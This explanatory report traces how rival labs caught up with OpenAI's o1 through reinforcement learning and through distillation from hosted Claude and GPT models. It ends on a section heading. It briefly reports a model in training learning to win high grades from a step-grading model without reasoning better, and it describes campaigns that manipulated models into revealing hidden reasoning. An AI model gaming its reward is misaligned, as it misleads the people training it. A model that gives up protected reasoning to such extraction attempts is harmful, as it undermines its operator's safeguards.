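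Reinforcement learning doesn't require written solutions. The model attempts a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as a maths problem with a known result or a programming task with tests. DeepSeek rewarded a correct attempt with 1 and an incorrect one with 0, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. The training program then adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Over thousands of rounds, the model's written reasoning gets longer and includes more checks and changes of approach, because these lead to more correct answers. The method works less well for tasks like essay writing, where no program can reliably tell a good answer from a bad one.

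### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, published on 12 September 2024, said in a few sentences that the company had used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve o1's chain of thought. It also included two graphs of o1's accuracy on AIME, a competition for strong American high-school mathematicians. Accuracy rose smoothly as OpenAI used more compute for reinforcement learning and as the model used more compute on each answer. Like GPT-4's scaling curve, the graphs gave rivals evidence that more compute would bring further gains.

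GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the 2024 AIME problems on a single attempt, while o1-preview, an early version of o1, solved 44.6% and o1 solved 74.4%. OpenAI offered hosted access to o1-preview that day, in ChatGPT and to selected API users, but only announced the full o1.

OpenAI did not explain its algorithm, its training problems or how it rewarded answers. It also hid the raw chains of thought and showed users a summary instead. It said it had weighed user experience, "competitive advantage" and the option of monitoring the raw reasoning for problems such as manipulation. But it published o1-preview's full chains of thought on several difficult problems, so rivals could see the kind of reasoning they were trying to reproduce.

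### Who followed o1, and how closely

| Model and developer | Date | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | What outsiders got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview: OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 44.6% | 73.3% | Hosted access, reasoning hidden |
| R1-Lite-Preview: DeepSeek | 20 November 2024 | 52.5% | – | Hosted access, reasoning visible |
| QwQ-32B-Preview: Alibaba | 27 November 2024 | 50.0% | 54.5% | Weights |
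| o1, December version: OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 79.2% | 75.7% | Hosted access, reasoning hidden |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, first version: Google | 19 December 2024 | 35.5% | 58.6% | Hosted access, reasoning visible |
| R1: DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 79.8% | 71.5% | Weights and a method paper |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, second version: Google | 21 January 2025 | 73.3% | 74.2% | Hosted access, reasoning visible |

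GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions. The o1-preview scores are OpenAI's own, the R1-Lite score comes from *Reasoning Revealed*, and Google's scores come from *Gemini Thinks Faster*. Guo and colleagues report the rest.

DeepSeek (2024) announced R1-Lite-Preview 69 days after OpenAI's post and promised to release an open model later. A week later, *QwQ* (Willison, 2024) described an openly licensed model from Alibaba's Qwen team as "clearly inspired" by o1. That model came without a research paper (ETCentric, *Qwen with Questions*, 2024). In December, *Gemini 2.0 Flash “Thinking mode”* (Willison, 2024) described Google's model as the company's first of the o1 type. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, published *Kimi k1.5: Scaling Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* in January 2025 (cited in *Beyond Model Scaling*, 2026). R1's paper came out the same month, probably too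 late for Moonshot to have built its model from DeepSeek's description.

The first few models to follow o1-preview matched it only in part. A user who tried R1-Lite wrote in the forum thread *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights* (2024) that it was level with o1-preview on high-school competition maths but worse than the original GPT-4 at understanding a short story. Alibaba's preview was ahead of o1-preview on AIME but 19 points behind on GPQA Diamond. Google's first version was behind on both.

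R1 was a much closer match, and it was compared with the full o1. According to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, o1 did better on six of the 11 scores that DeepSeek reported for both models. R1 was slightly better on AIME and on another set of competition problems, while o1 was well ahead on a test of obscure facts (47.0% to 30.1%) and on one of the coding tests (61.7% to 53.3%). Epoch thought o1 was probably a little better overall, because developers tend to publish scores that flatter their own models. Results on the 2025 AIME, a maths contest too recent to be in R1's training data, support this, with o1 solving 80% of the problems and R1 solving 75%.

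R1 came 130 days after OpenAI announced o1 and 34 days after the December version. It scores two points below that version on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (Jan 2025)*. Open-weight models took 14 to 16 months to match GPT-4, and even recently they have trailed the frontier by about four months on average, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

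### Why the followers were so quick

A developer that already had a model could add reasoning training cheaply. DeepSeek started from the base version of DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model it had just finished. On 512 NVIDIA H800 chips, the main stage of reinforcement learning took about 198 hours, and the training that produced the final R1 took about 80 more. At $2 per chip-hour, this training and the generation of some training examples cost $294,000 in total. Matching GPT-3 or GPT-4, by contrast, had required training a large new model from scratch.

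The base model, V3, cost far more to train, about $5.3 million by Epoch's estimate. Epoch thought that having such a good, cheap base model was most of the difficulty. Neither figure includes experiments or salaries. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3*, warns that later analyses cast doubt on DeepSeek's claims about cost, but Epoch checked the V3 figures against the model's design and found them, if anything, high.

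Epoch AI estimates total training compute at 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for R1 and 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> for o1. The o1 figure is speculative because it assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and used comparatively little compute for the reasoning stage. If that estimate is roughly right, DeepSeek got a comparable result with about a tenth of the compute.

Low cost explains why followers could move fast once they knew what to do, but it doesn't explain how they found out. OpenAI's announcement clearly helped. One commenter in the forum thread argued that catching up is much easier after someone has proved that an idea works and given hints, including the sample transcripts. The hints mentioned reinforcement learning and long chains of thought but didn't specify the rest of the method. *o1 a technical primer*, an outsider's reading of the release, concluded that OpenAI had not used an explicit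 search algorithm.

Early in R1's development, DeepSeek tried explicit search anyway, using Monte Carlo tree search, the technique that Google DeepMind's AlphaGo had used to look ahead in the board game Go. Language has far more possible next moves than Go, and DeepSeek couldn't train a good enough model to judge which partial answers were promising. It also tried rewarding each step of the working separately. This required a second model to grade the steps, and the model in training learned to get high grades without reasoning better. A follower with only OpenAI's announcement had to rule out such alternatives by experiment.

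Many of the ideas were already public. DeepSeek had published R1's core algorithm earlier in 2024, in a paper on mathematics. Another commenter in the thread mentioned a year of papers on this kind of training and a year of rumours that OpenAI was working on it. The first commenter used press reports to date OpenAI's breakthrough to about the summer of 2023, which would put DeepSeek up to a year and a half behind. If that date is right, OpenAI kept its lead for more than a year while it disclosed nothing, then lost most of it within months of the announcement. The announcement may have prompted rivals to start work, but the timing would also fit if they had started earlier, from the papers and rumours, and were nearly finished.

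Some evidence suggests that rivals had started. Guo and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, produced a model that solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own chat version. They chose this base model because it was older than o1 and so couldn't have learned from o1's reasoning. They don't make clear whether they also ran the experiment before o1's launch. If they did, DeepSeek had the method working on a small scale without help from OpenAI.

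Google traced its work on such systems back more than a decade, to programs like AlphaGo, in VentureBeat's *Google releases free Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking model, pressuring OpenAI's premium strategy*. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking is Google's answer to OpenAI's o1* reported that Google had brought back Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer, to focus on reasoning models. Neither fact shows when Google began training a reasoning model.

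### Did DeepSeek copy OpenAI's outputs?

The more contentious explanation is that DeepSeek trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Media reports in January 2025 said that OpenAI researchers suspected this. DeepSeek responded in September, when Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. The company told the referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

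DeepSeek trained V3's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books, and it admitted that some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers". But V3's data ended in July 2024, two months before o1 came out, so those answers must have come from earlier models. They may have made the base model better at maths and code without teaching it o1's long chains of thought.

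The outside experts Scientific American interviewed mostly accepted the denial. Huan Sun of Ohio State University called it as convincing as anything one could expect in a publication. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, said he couldn't be completely sure, but that other labs' attempts to replicate R1 suggested the recipe worked well enough without OpenAI's data. OpenAI had also hidden o1's raw reasoning, which would have been the most useful part to copy. Later disputes over developers training on Claude and GPT outputs involve much more direct evidence.

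Most likely, o1 showed rivals which of several known approaches to put their compute into, and those with a strong base model and reinforcement learning experience could act on this within weeks. The dates can't show how much longer they would have taken without o1.

### The algorithm behind R1

DeepSeek's algorithm is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question, the current model writes a group of *G* answers, and a program gives each one a reward, *r<sub>i</sub>*. The training program then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

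*A<sub>i</sub>* = (*r<sub>i</sub>* − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The result, *A<sub>i</sub>*, is the answer's advantage. DeepSeek used groups of 16. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. (This ignores an additional reward for formatting the answer correctly.) If only one answer is correct, its advantage is about 3.9, so a rare success has a larger effect.

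The program then changes the weights to increase the average, over all the answers, of

min(*ρ<sub>i</sub>A<sub>i</sub>*, clip(*ρ<sub>i</sub>*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) *A<sub>i</sub>*) − *βD*

Here *ρ<sub>i</sub>* is the updated model's probability of writing answer *i*, divided by the probability under the model that wrote it. Increasing the average makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The clip function removes any benefit from raising a good answer's probability beyond a set limit in one update. *D* measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and *β* sets the size of the penalty for moving.

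When every answer in a group is wrong, all the rewards are equal and the group gives no information about which answers to favour. A weak base model therefore learns very little from hard problems. DeepSeek saw this in its first trials, where models with 7 and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful progress on AIME. It succeeded only after moving to models with 32 billion parameters or more.

GRPO's main advantage over PPO, the usual algorithm, is that it uses less memory and compute. PPO trains a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict the reward from a partial answer, and GRPO does not. In one of DeepSeek's tests, PPO with a common default setting did considerably worse than GRPO, but after careful tuning it did almost as well. Labs trying to replicate the results could therefore probably have managed without GRPO, though they would have needed more memory and more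 trial runs.

DeepSeek first applied GRPO directly to V3's base model, without any worked examples. The result, R1-Zero, went from solving 15.6% of the AIME problems to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its working was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* divides the training of R1 itself into four stages:

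1. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable solutions, which it made by cleaning up R1-Zero's outputs.
2. It ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems again.
3. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct solutions, added 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing, and fine-tuned the base model on all of them.
4. It ran a last round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

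R1 solved only two percentage points more of the AIME problems than R1-Zero. Most of the improvement was in other areas, such as following instructions, where R1 scored 83.3% on a test compared with 46.6% for R1-Zero.

The January paper described this recipe but didn't state how many questions and answers DeepSeek had used in each step. Epoch therefore assumed 1,024 questions with 64 answers each, as in DeepSeek's earlier work, and estimated that R1's reasoning training had cost about $1 million. The current version of the paper gives 32 questions with 16 answers each, along with the $294,000 cost. DeepSeek has not published the training data. The earliest followers therefore had a good outline of the method and a finished model, but had to find their own training questions and work out some of the settings.

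### Why R1's outputs were worth more than its algorithm

DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples from the third stage to fine-tune six smaller models from Alibaba and Meta, without reinforcement learning. To test whether a small model could do as well without R1's help, DeepSeek put Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
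|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

Distillation did better on every test, by nearly 26 percentage points on AIME, probably because a smaller model rarely finds a good long solution on its own, which leaves reinforcement learning little to reward. A larger model finds such solutions more often, and the small one can then learn from hundreds of thousands of them. The comparison covers only one training recipe, though. DeepSeek thought reinforcement learning after distillation could improve the small models a lot further, but left that experiment to others.

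The models trained to imitate ChatGPT in 2023 had picked up its style but not its abilities. R1's outputs were more useful for training other models because they showed the full reasoning, and because DeepSeek had kept only the solutions that reached the right answer. Epoch observed that even limited fine-tuning on such reasoning can turn a base model into a competent reasoner, which would explain why OpenAI hid o1's reasoning.

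Releasing R1's weights therefore helped followers more than a method paper alone could have. Followers with only the paper had to repeat the reinforcement learning, which on a 32-billion-parameter model gave a worse result than training on R1's solutions. With the weights, they could generate solutions to any problems they liked, with all of the working, and DeepSeek could not cut them off. Many didn't need to generate solutions themselves, because DeepSeek also released the six distilled models.

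Hosted access to R1 offered some of the same benefits, since DeepSeek showed the reasoning and charged little for it. The 800,000 examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, which would have cost about $9,400 at R1's initial price of $2.19 per million output tokens. At o1-preview's price of $60 per million, they would have cost about $260,000, and the buyer would not have seen the raw reasoning. Such a dataset would actually cost more in both cases, because many attempts are wrong and must be discarded.

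Distillation has limits as a way to catch up. Smaller models retain less of R1's ability, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version solved only 28.9% of the AIME problems. None of the six distilled models matched R1's score on any of these tests. Guo and colleagues concluded that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

### What followed R1 in early 2025

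Small teams began to reproduce parts of R1 almost at once, but most of their results were narrow. TinyZero applied R1-Zero's kind of training to simple number puzzles. Hugging Face's Open-R1 project set out to rebuild the data and training code that DeepSeek had not released. A third project, s1, fine-tuned an Alibaba model on just 1,000 worked solutions from Google's Gemini thinking model. It relied on Google's decision to show the model's reasoning and did not test DeepSeek's method.

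DeepScaleR, which *RLVE* (2025) cites, went further by adding reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model. Its title advertises a better result than o1-preview's, but that result was in maths. The model it started from scored 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, less than half of o1-preview's 73.3%. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) cites several more projects that had appeared by May, including Logic-RL, which used rule-based rewards, and DAPO, an open-source system for large-scale reinforcement learning.

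The strongest early follower was a large company, Alibaba. On 5 March, 44 days after R1, it released QwQ-32B and said that the model performed comparably to R1 with less than a twentieth of the parameters. Alibaba credited reinforcement learning on a strong base model (quoted in Willison, 2025, *QwQ-32B*). If the claim holds, reinforcement learning could take a model of this size far above DeepSeek's 47.0%. Alibaba had released its first reasoning model two months before R1, so R1's paper can't account for all of its progress, and the 44 days don't measure how long it took to replicate R1.

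R1 influenced research beyond these projects. Sun told Scientific American that almost all work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025 up to that point might have drawn on R1 in some way. People had downloaded the model 10.9 million times by September. R1 also affected what other companies disclosed. Several Chinese developers released open-weight models after R1, and Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, cited DeepSeek as a reason for opening ERNIE 4.5.

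## Claude and GPT models: training on the outputs of hosted systems

DeepSeek released R1's weights, so followers could generate as many of its outputs as they liked. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models, Claude and GPT, private. A follower can still send these models questions and train on the answers, although the terms of use forbid doing so to build competing products. In 2026 both companies accused Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale. The accusations are the best evidence so far of how much hosted access alone might speed up a follower, but they mostly give the number of requests, and only the accused companies know what they did with the answers.

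### What a follower can learn from outputs

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token it might write next. In the original form of distillation, a student model learns to match all of the teacher's probabilities by minimising

−Σ<sub>*v*</sub> *p*(*v*) log *q*(*v*)

where *p*(*v*) is the teacher's probability for token *v* and *q*(*v*) is the student's. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies' APIs don't reveal enough for this. A follower sees only the token that the teacher chose, *w*, and minimises −log *q*(*w*) instead. Averaged over many samples, the two quantities are the same, so a follower with hosted access can still learn from the teacher but needs more outputs to learn as much.

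The most direct way to use these outputs is to train a model on them as worked solutions, as was done for R1's smaller versions. To train an agent, a model that uses software to carry out a task in many steps, a follower wants a record of the whole attempt. In a programming task, the record shows which files the model opened, which tests it ran and what it did when one failed. Public web pages contain few such records.

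A follower can also use a stronger model to grade its own model's answers, which helps most when no program can check them. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, gives the example of converting a large program into another language while keeping every feature working. Only a very capable model can judge whether such an attempt succeeded. A grade may be only a few words long, so the amount of text a follower collects is a poor measure of how much the grading helps.

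Stronger models can also clean a follower's data by removing duplicates and finding mistakes in reasoning. Lambert thinks most distillation consists of processing a lot of text in this way to get a small amount of good training data. The imitation experiments of 2023 showed that style is the easiest thing to copy, but it is also the least useful for catching up.

### What a follower still has to do itself

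Reinforcement learning is much harder to copy from a hosted model's outputs. GRPO and similar algorithms train a model on its own answers, so another company's model can't supply them. Lambert says generating these answers takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning. The follower also needs suitable tasks, software environments in which an agent can attempt them, and the engineering to run all of this on many chips.

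A developer that lost access to Claude but had a strong enough base model could still train a reasoning model without a teacher, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero.

Still, a teacher's outputs can make reinforcement learning far more productive, because fewer groups of answers are entirely wrong. If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, a group of 16 answers has a 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>16</sup> chance of containing at least one correct answer. That chance is 15% when *p* is 1% and 81% when *p* is 10%. If fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions raises *p* from 1% to 10%, the model can learn from more than five times as many groups. CNAS describes this as a flywheel, because each improvement lets the model learn from harder problems.

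### The accusations against Chinese developers

The first accusations of 2026 came in February. According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, Google reported a campaign that sent more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, and OpenAI told the US Congress that DeepSeek was using disguised methods to copy American models.

Anthropic gave much more detail on 23 February in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), where it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, the company accused operators linked to Alibaba of a larger campaign between 22 April and 5 June. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reports more than 28.8 million exchanges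 through almost 25,000 accounts.

| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | What the requests targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Reasoning by agents, software engineering, long tasks |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning by agents, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, safe answers to politically sensitive questions |

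*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report from another US think tank, SCSP, gives a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 accounts. The company figures add up to 45.35 million exchanges. The totals differ because Anthropic gave its February total as "over 16 million", while its figures for the three companies add up to 16.55 million. All of these numbers are minimums and come from Anthropic.

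Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It says the companies got around this by using resellers, who spread the requests over many accounts and mixed them with those of ordinary customers. The Alibaba figures average about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might send. An account sending that many would not look suspicious on its own, so Anthropic had to look for the same kinds of request across many accounts.

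Anthropic says it identified the first three companies with high confidence, using network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders can't check this evidence, but it is much more specific than the suspicions about R1.

MiniMax's case is the most direct evidence on timing. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours. Hosted access therefore let a follower start collecting data from a new model almost immediately, though MiniMax still had to turn the answers into usable training data and complete a training run.

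### Government claims and the companies' replies

On 23 April, the White House science office issued a memo accusing foreign organisations, mostly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Its director, Michael Kratsios, said distillation let them release models that seemed to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", quoted in PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Anthropic's letter. DeepSeek's earlier denial about R1 concerned OpenAI's models, so it doesn't address Anthropic's accusation.

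US officials then made a similar claim about Moonshot's Kimi K3, a model that came close to the leading American models in July. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers saw no evidence for the claim and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, praised K3 but thought it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had used OpenAI's models.

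On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies, including the four that Anthropic had accused. They called distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop models, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on 30 September. Its report, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, said that people had been trying to extract its models' hidden reasoning since at least the first week of July. According to OpenAI, they had manipulated the models into revealing the reasoning, and had not broken into its databases or stored conversations. *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* (Downing, 2026) reports 16,000 requests from 4,000 accounts.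 OpenAI linked a central part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that the company offered no hard evidence for this.

This campaign is unlikely to explain Kimi K3, because Brockman was already discussing the model on 22 July, about three weeks after the first activity OpenAI noticed. Moonshot could have used the reasoning in a later model, or OpenAI might have missed earlier requests.

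The 16,000 requests were also far fewer than the millions that Anthropic reported, but hidden reasoning is more valuable per request than ordinary answers. If even a tenth of the requests succeeded, they produced more examples than the 1,000 that the s1 project used.

### How far 100 billion tokens might go

DeepSeek distilled R1 with roughly 4 billion tokens of examples. In an Epoch AI essay on how followers keep up, Anson Ho compared this with what MiniMax might have got from Claude. He assumed 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each, or 100 billion tokens, 25 times as much as DeepSeek used.

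Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and got a higher estimate, 150 to 400 billion tokens for MiniMax and Moonshot together. He had helped develop Olmo 3, an open model whose fine-tuning dataset had 20 billion tokens, and thought a dataset ten times that size would be reasonable. By that standard, the two companies collected enough to improve their models meaningfully.

The length of an exchange is the weakest part of both estimates, because Anthropic published only the number of exchanges. Even at 1,000 tokens each, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would contain 13 billion tokens, about three times as many as DeepSeek used. But a coding agent often resends the same files and earlier steps with each request, so many of the tokens may be repeats. Others may come from cleaning data or grading answers, and would never go into a training set.

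MiniMax therefore probably had more than enough material for distillation on R1's scale. The effect on its models is less clear, partly because a frontier model in 2026 has to do much more than solve maths and programming problems. Lambert also warns that a teacher's outputs sometimes make a student worse, for reasons researchers don't fully understand. A follower has to run experiments on its own chips to find a mixture of data that helps.

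Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. His estimate seems right if DeepSeek used them mainly as worked solutions, since it had needed five times as many examples to distil R1. It is less certain if DeepSeek used Claude mainly for grading, because grading could influence a training run without adding much text to it.

### Estimates of the saving in compute

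Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Ho asked whether training on the outputs of stronger models could make up for a gap that large. He guessed that it could cut the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The evidence, which he called patchy, comes from three quite different comparisons.

In the first, he looked at how much more pre-training compute Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models would have needed to match their versions distilled from R1. (Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text.) They would have needed several times as much on GPQA Diamond, but hundreds of times as much or more on MATH, a set of competition problems. These results differ too much between benchmarks to support a single figure for general ability.

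Ho's second comparison was Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers used distillation along with other improvements, so Ho treats the sixfold reduction in tokens as an upper limit on what distillation contributed.

The third was OpenAI's "mini" models, which are distilled from its larger ones. Judging by their speed, they may have several times fewer parameters. But people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge. OpenAI also has full access to the larger model, including its token probabilities, so an outsider would probably gain less capability from training on the same number of outputs.

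These savings are in different units. Cutting either parameters or tokens sixfold would reduce training compute about sixfold if nothing else changed, but in practice other things do change. None of the three comparisons involves an outside company building a frontier model using only an API.

Ho's estimate can be converted into time with one more assumption. Suppose a follower's effective compute (its chips multiplied by the efficiency of its methods) grows by a factor of *g* each year. A saving by a factor of *s* then brings its next model forward by

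*t* = log *s* / log *g* years

A threefold saving would be worth about six months if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and about nine and a half months if it grows fourfold, to take two illustrative rates. This calculation applies the saving to all of the follower's compute, including reinforcement learning and experiments, where distillation helps less, so the real gain is probably smaller. Even a few months would matter, though, because open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months on average.

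### Why estimates of the effect differ

Lambert accepts that training on outputs helps, especially when a follower has no training process of its own for a skill. He calls distillation a shortcut to more compute, because a company that can't buy enough chips can pay for answers generated on someone else's. But he doesn't consider it crucial to the Chinese companies' abilities, and he expects its effect on their lag to be hard to measure. His main reason is that the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, and the Chinese companies' published research shows that they are very good at it. He wrote in February, before Anthropic accused Alibaba, but a larger number of exchanges would not change that argument.

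Anthropic thinks the effect is much larger. Its policy paper *2028* (2026) argues that Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier only because of their talent, gaps in US chip rules and distillation. It says the US might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it cut off access to both chips and model outputs, compared with "at least several months" when the paper was published in May 2026. The paper doesn't estimate how much of the increase would come from stopping distillation, and a large part could come from the chip restrictions. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer, since it sells the model that it says others are copying.

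CNAS offers indirect evidence that the effect is large. It argues that competent companies in a fiercely competitive market would not keep running distillation campaigns if they weren't worthwhile. It also cites Chinese researchers who have described distillation as a shortcut the industry relies on. But buying answers costs far less than building a data centre, so the campaigns could be worthwhile even if they brought only a modest improvement.

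CNAS also notes that China has few companies that pay experts to write training data, an industry that American developers use heavily. Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, heard the same thing when he visited most of the leading Chinese developers in 2026, but he drew a different conclusion. He thinks independent companies such as Moonshot and MiniMax distil mainly because they lack good data, whereas Alibaba and ByteDance can get data from their other businesses. He expects losing access to American models to be only a temporary setback, because building a data industry is much easier than making advanced chips.

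The accusation against Alibaba weakens Xu's distinction. He had observed that Anthropic hadn't accused any big technology companies, but it later made its largest accusation against one of them. Alibaba may have needed Claude's outputs less than MiniMax did and still found them worth collecting.

Benchmark scores don't settle how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. SCSP put the gap between the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index at roughly 26 points in September 2023, 3 when R1 came out in January 2025 and 9 that November. SCSP is worried about distillation but says the narrowing doesn't prove that distillation caused it, and that Chinese engineers made real advances of their own. Chinese models also do relatively well at science and programming and worse on abstract puzzles. CNAS points out that this would fit with distillation, which may work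 best for science and programming, but also with companies spending limited compute on the skills that customers pay for.

### Borrowing by American companies

Leading developers can also borrow from followers, and open-weight models make this easy. An American company can download one from a Chinese developer, study its design and generate as many outputs as it likes without needing anyone to sell it access. Ho had heard suggestions that Anthropic's models might have trained on text from DeepSeek's, but he gave no evidence for them and did not endorse them.

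Some researchers look for signs that one model was trained on another's outputs by comparing the words and phrases each overuses. One such analysis could suggest that DeepSeek switched from using OpenAI's outputs to Gemini's. Ho was unsure how much weight to give it. Models can also come to overuse the same phrases by accident, when their training data includes AI-written web pages, as DeepSeek-V3's did.

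Borrowing affects the gap less when both sides do it. If a new method makes both sides twice as efficient, a tenfold difference in compute remains tenfold. Ho thinks distillation is an exception because a weaker model has much more to learn from a stronger one than the other way round. He doesn't think followers have much of an advantage with published methods, and the companies with the most compute can often make the best use of a new idea.

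### Hiding the reasoning

OpenAI began hiding its models' raw reasoning with o1. Google showed Gemini's at first, then hid it too, and Lambert thinks fear of distillation was the likely reason. A November 2026 experiment by OpenAI supports this precaution. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, and that those that learned from the exact reasoning did better than those that learned from summaries, even after some reinforcement learning.

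OpenAI also strengthened its protections by scanning more of its models' output for leaked reasoning and limiting how users can reuse hidden reasoning from earlier in a conversation. In its internal tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Attackers who know about the new protections may do better than OpenAI's testers.

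These measures protect only the reasoning. A follower can still collect final answers, grades and records of a model using software, and much of what Anthropic reported fell into these categories. Anthropic's response in February was broader. The company built tools to spot coordinated accounts, tightened identity checks and shared information with other companies, and it was working on ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for training.

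These measures also hurt honest customers. O'Shei objects that people pay for the hidden reasoning and need to see it, because it is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. CNAS explains that cloud providers often promise customers privacy, so a developer that rents out its model through them may not see who is using it or for what. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that the US can stop distillation. Lambert agrees that stopping it would be close to impossible while companies sell API access, and he expects them to keep selling it.

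Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune at the end of June that US export controls still did not cover distillation. But a House committee had unanimously approved a bill against it in April.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The cleanest test would be to train the same model twice, once with a stronger model's outputs and once without. According to CNAS, nobody outside the accused companies can do this for a frontier model, because it would require the company's base model, its private data and the collected outputs, and the training runs could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers could run smaller versions with open-weight models, which would at least show how the benefit changes with the size of the student model and the amount of reinforcement learning that follows.

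A sudden loss of access would also help test these views. If Anthropic is right, Chinese developers would fall further behind and stay there. Xu's view implies that independent companies would lose ground for a while and then recover as they found other data. If Lambert is right, the lag might change too little to notice.

Comparing progress in particular skills would be more informative than the average lag, because it would help to separate the effect of losing access from that of a chip shortage. Losing access should slow progress most in tasks such as long software projects, where few models are good enough to learn from and programs can't easily grade the results. It should matter much less in maths, where a program can check the answers and a follower can learn from many other models. A chip shortage would slow progress in both.

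OpenAI's new protections don't provide this test, because followers can still collect answers. Even a complete cut-off would take time to have a visible effect, since developers could keep training on outputs they had already saved. They could also distil from Chinese open-weight models that were trained on Claude or GPT outputs, and no American company can withdraw those models.

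## Claude Mythos Preview and the mathematics of autumn 2026: results announced, the model withheld

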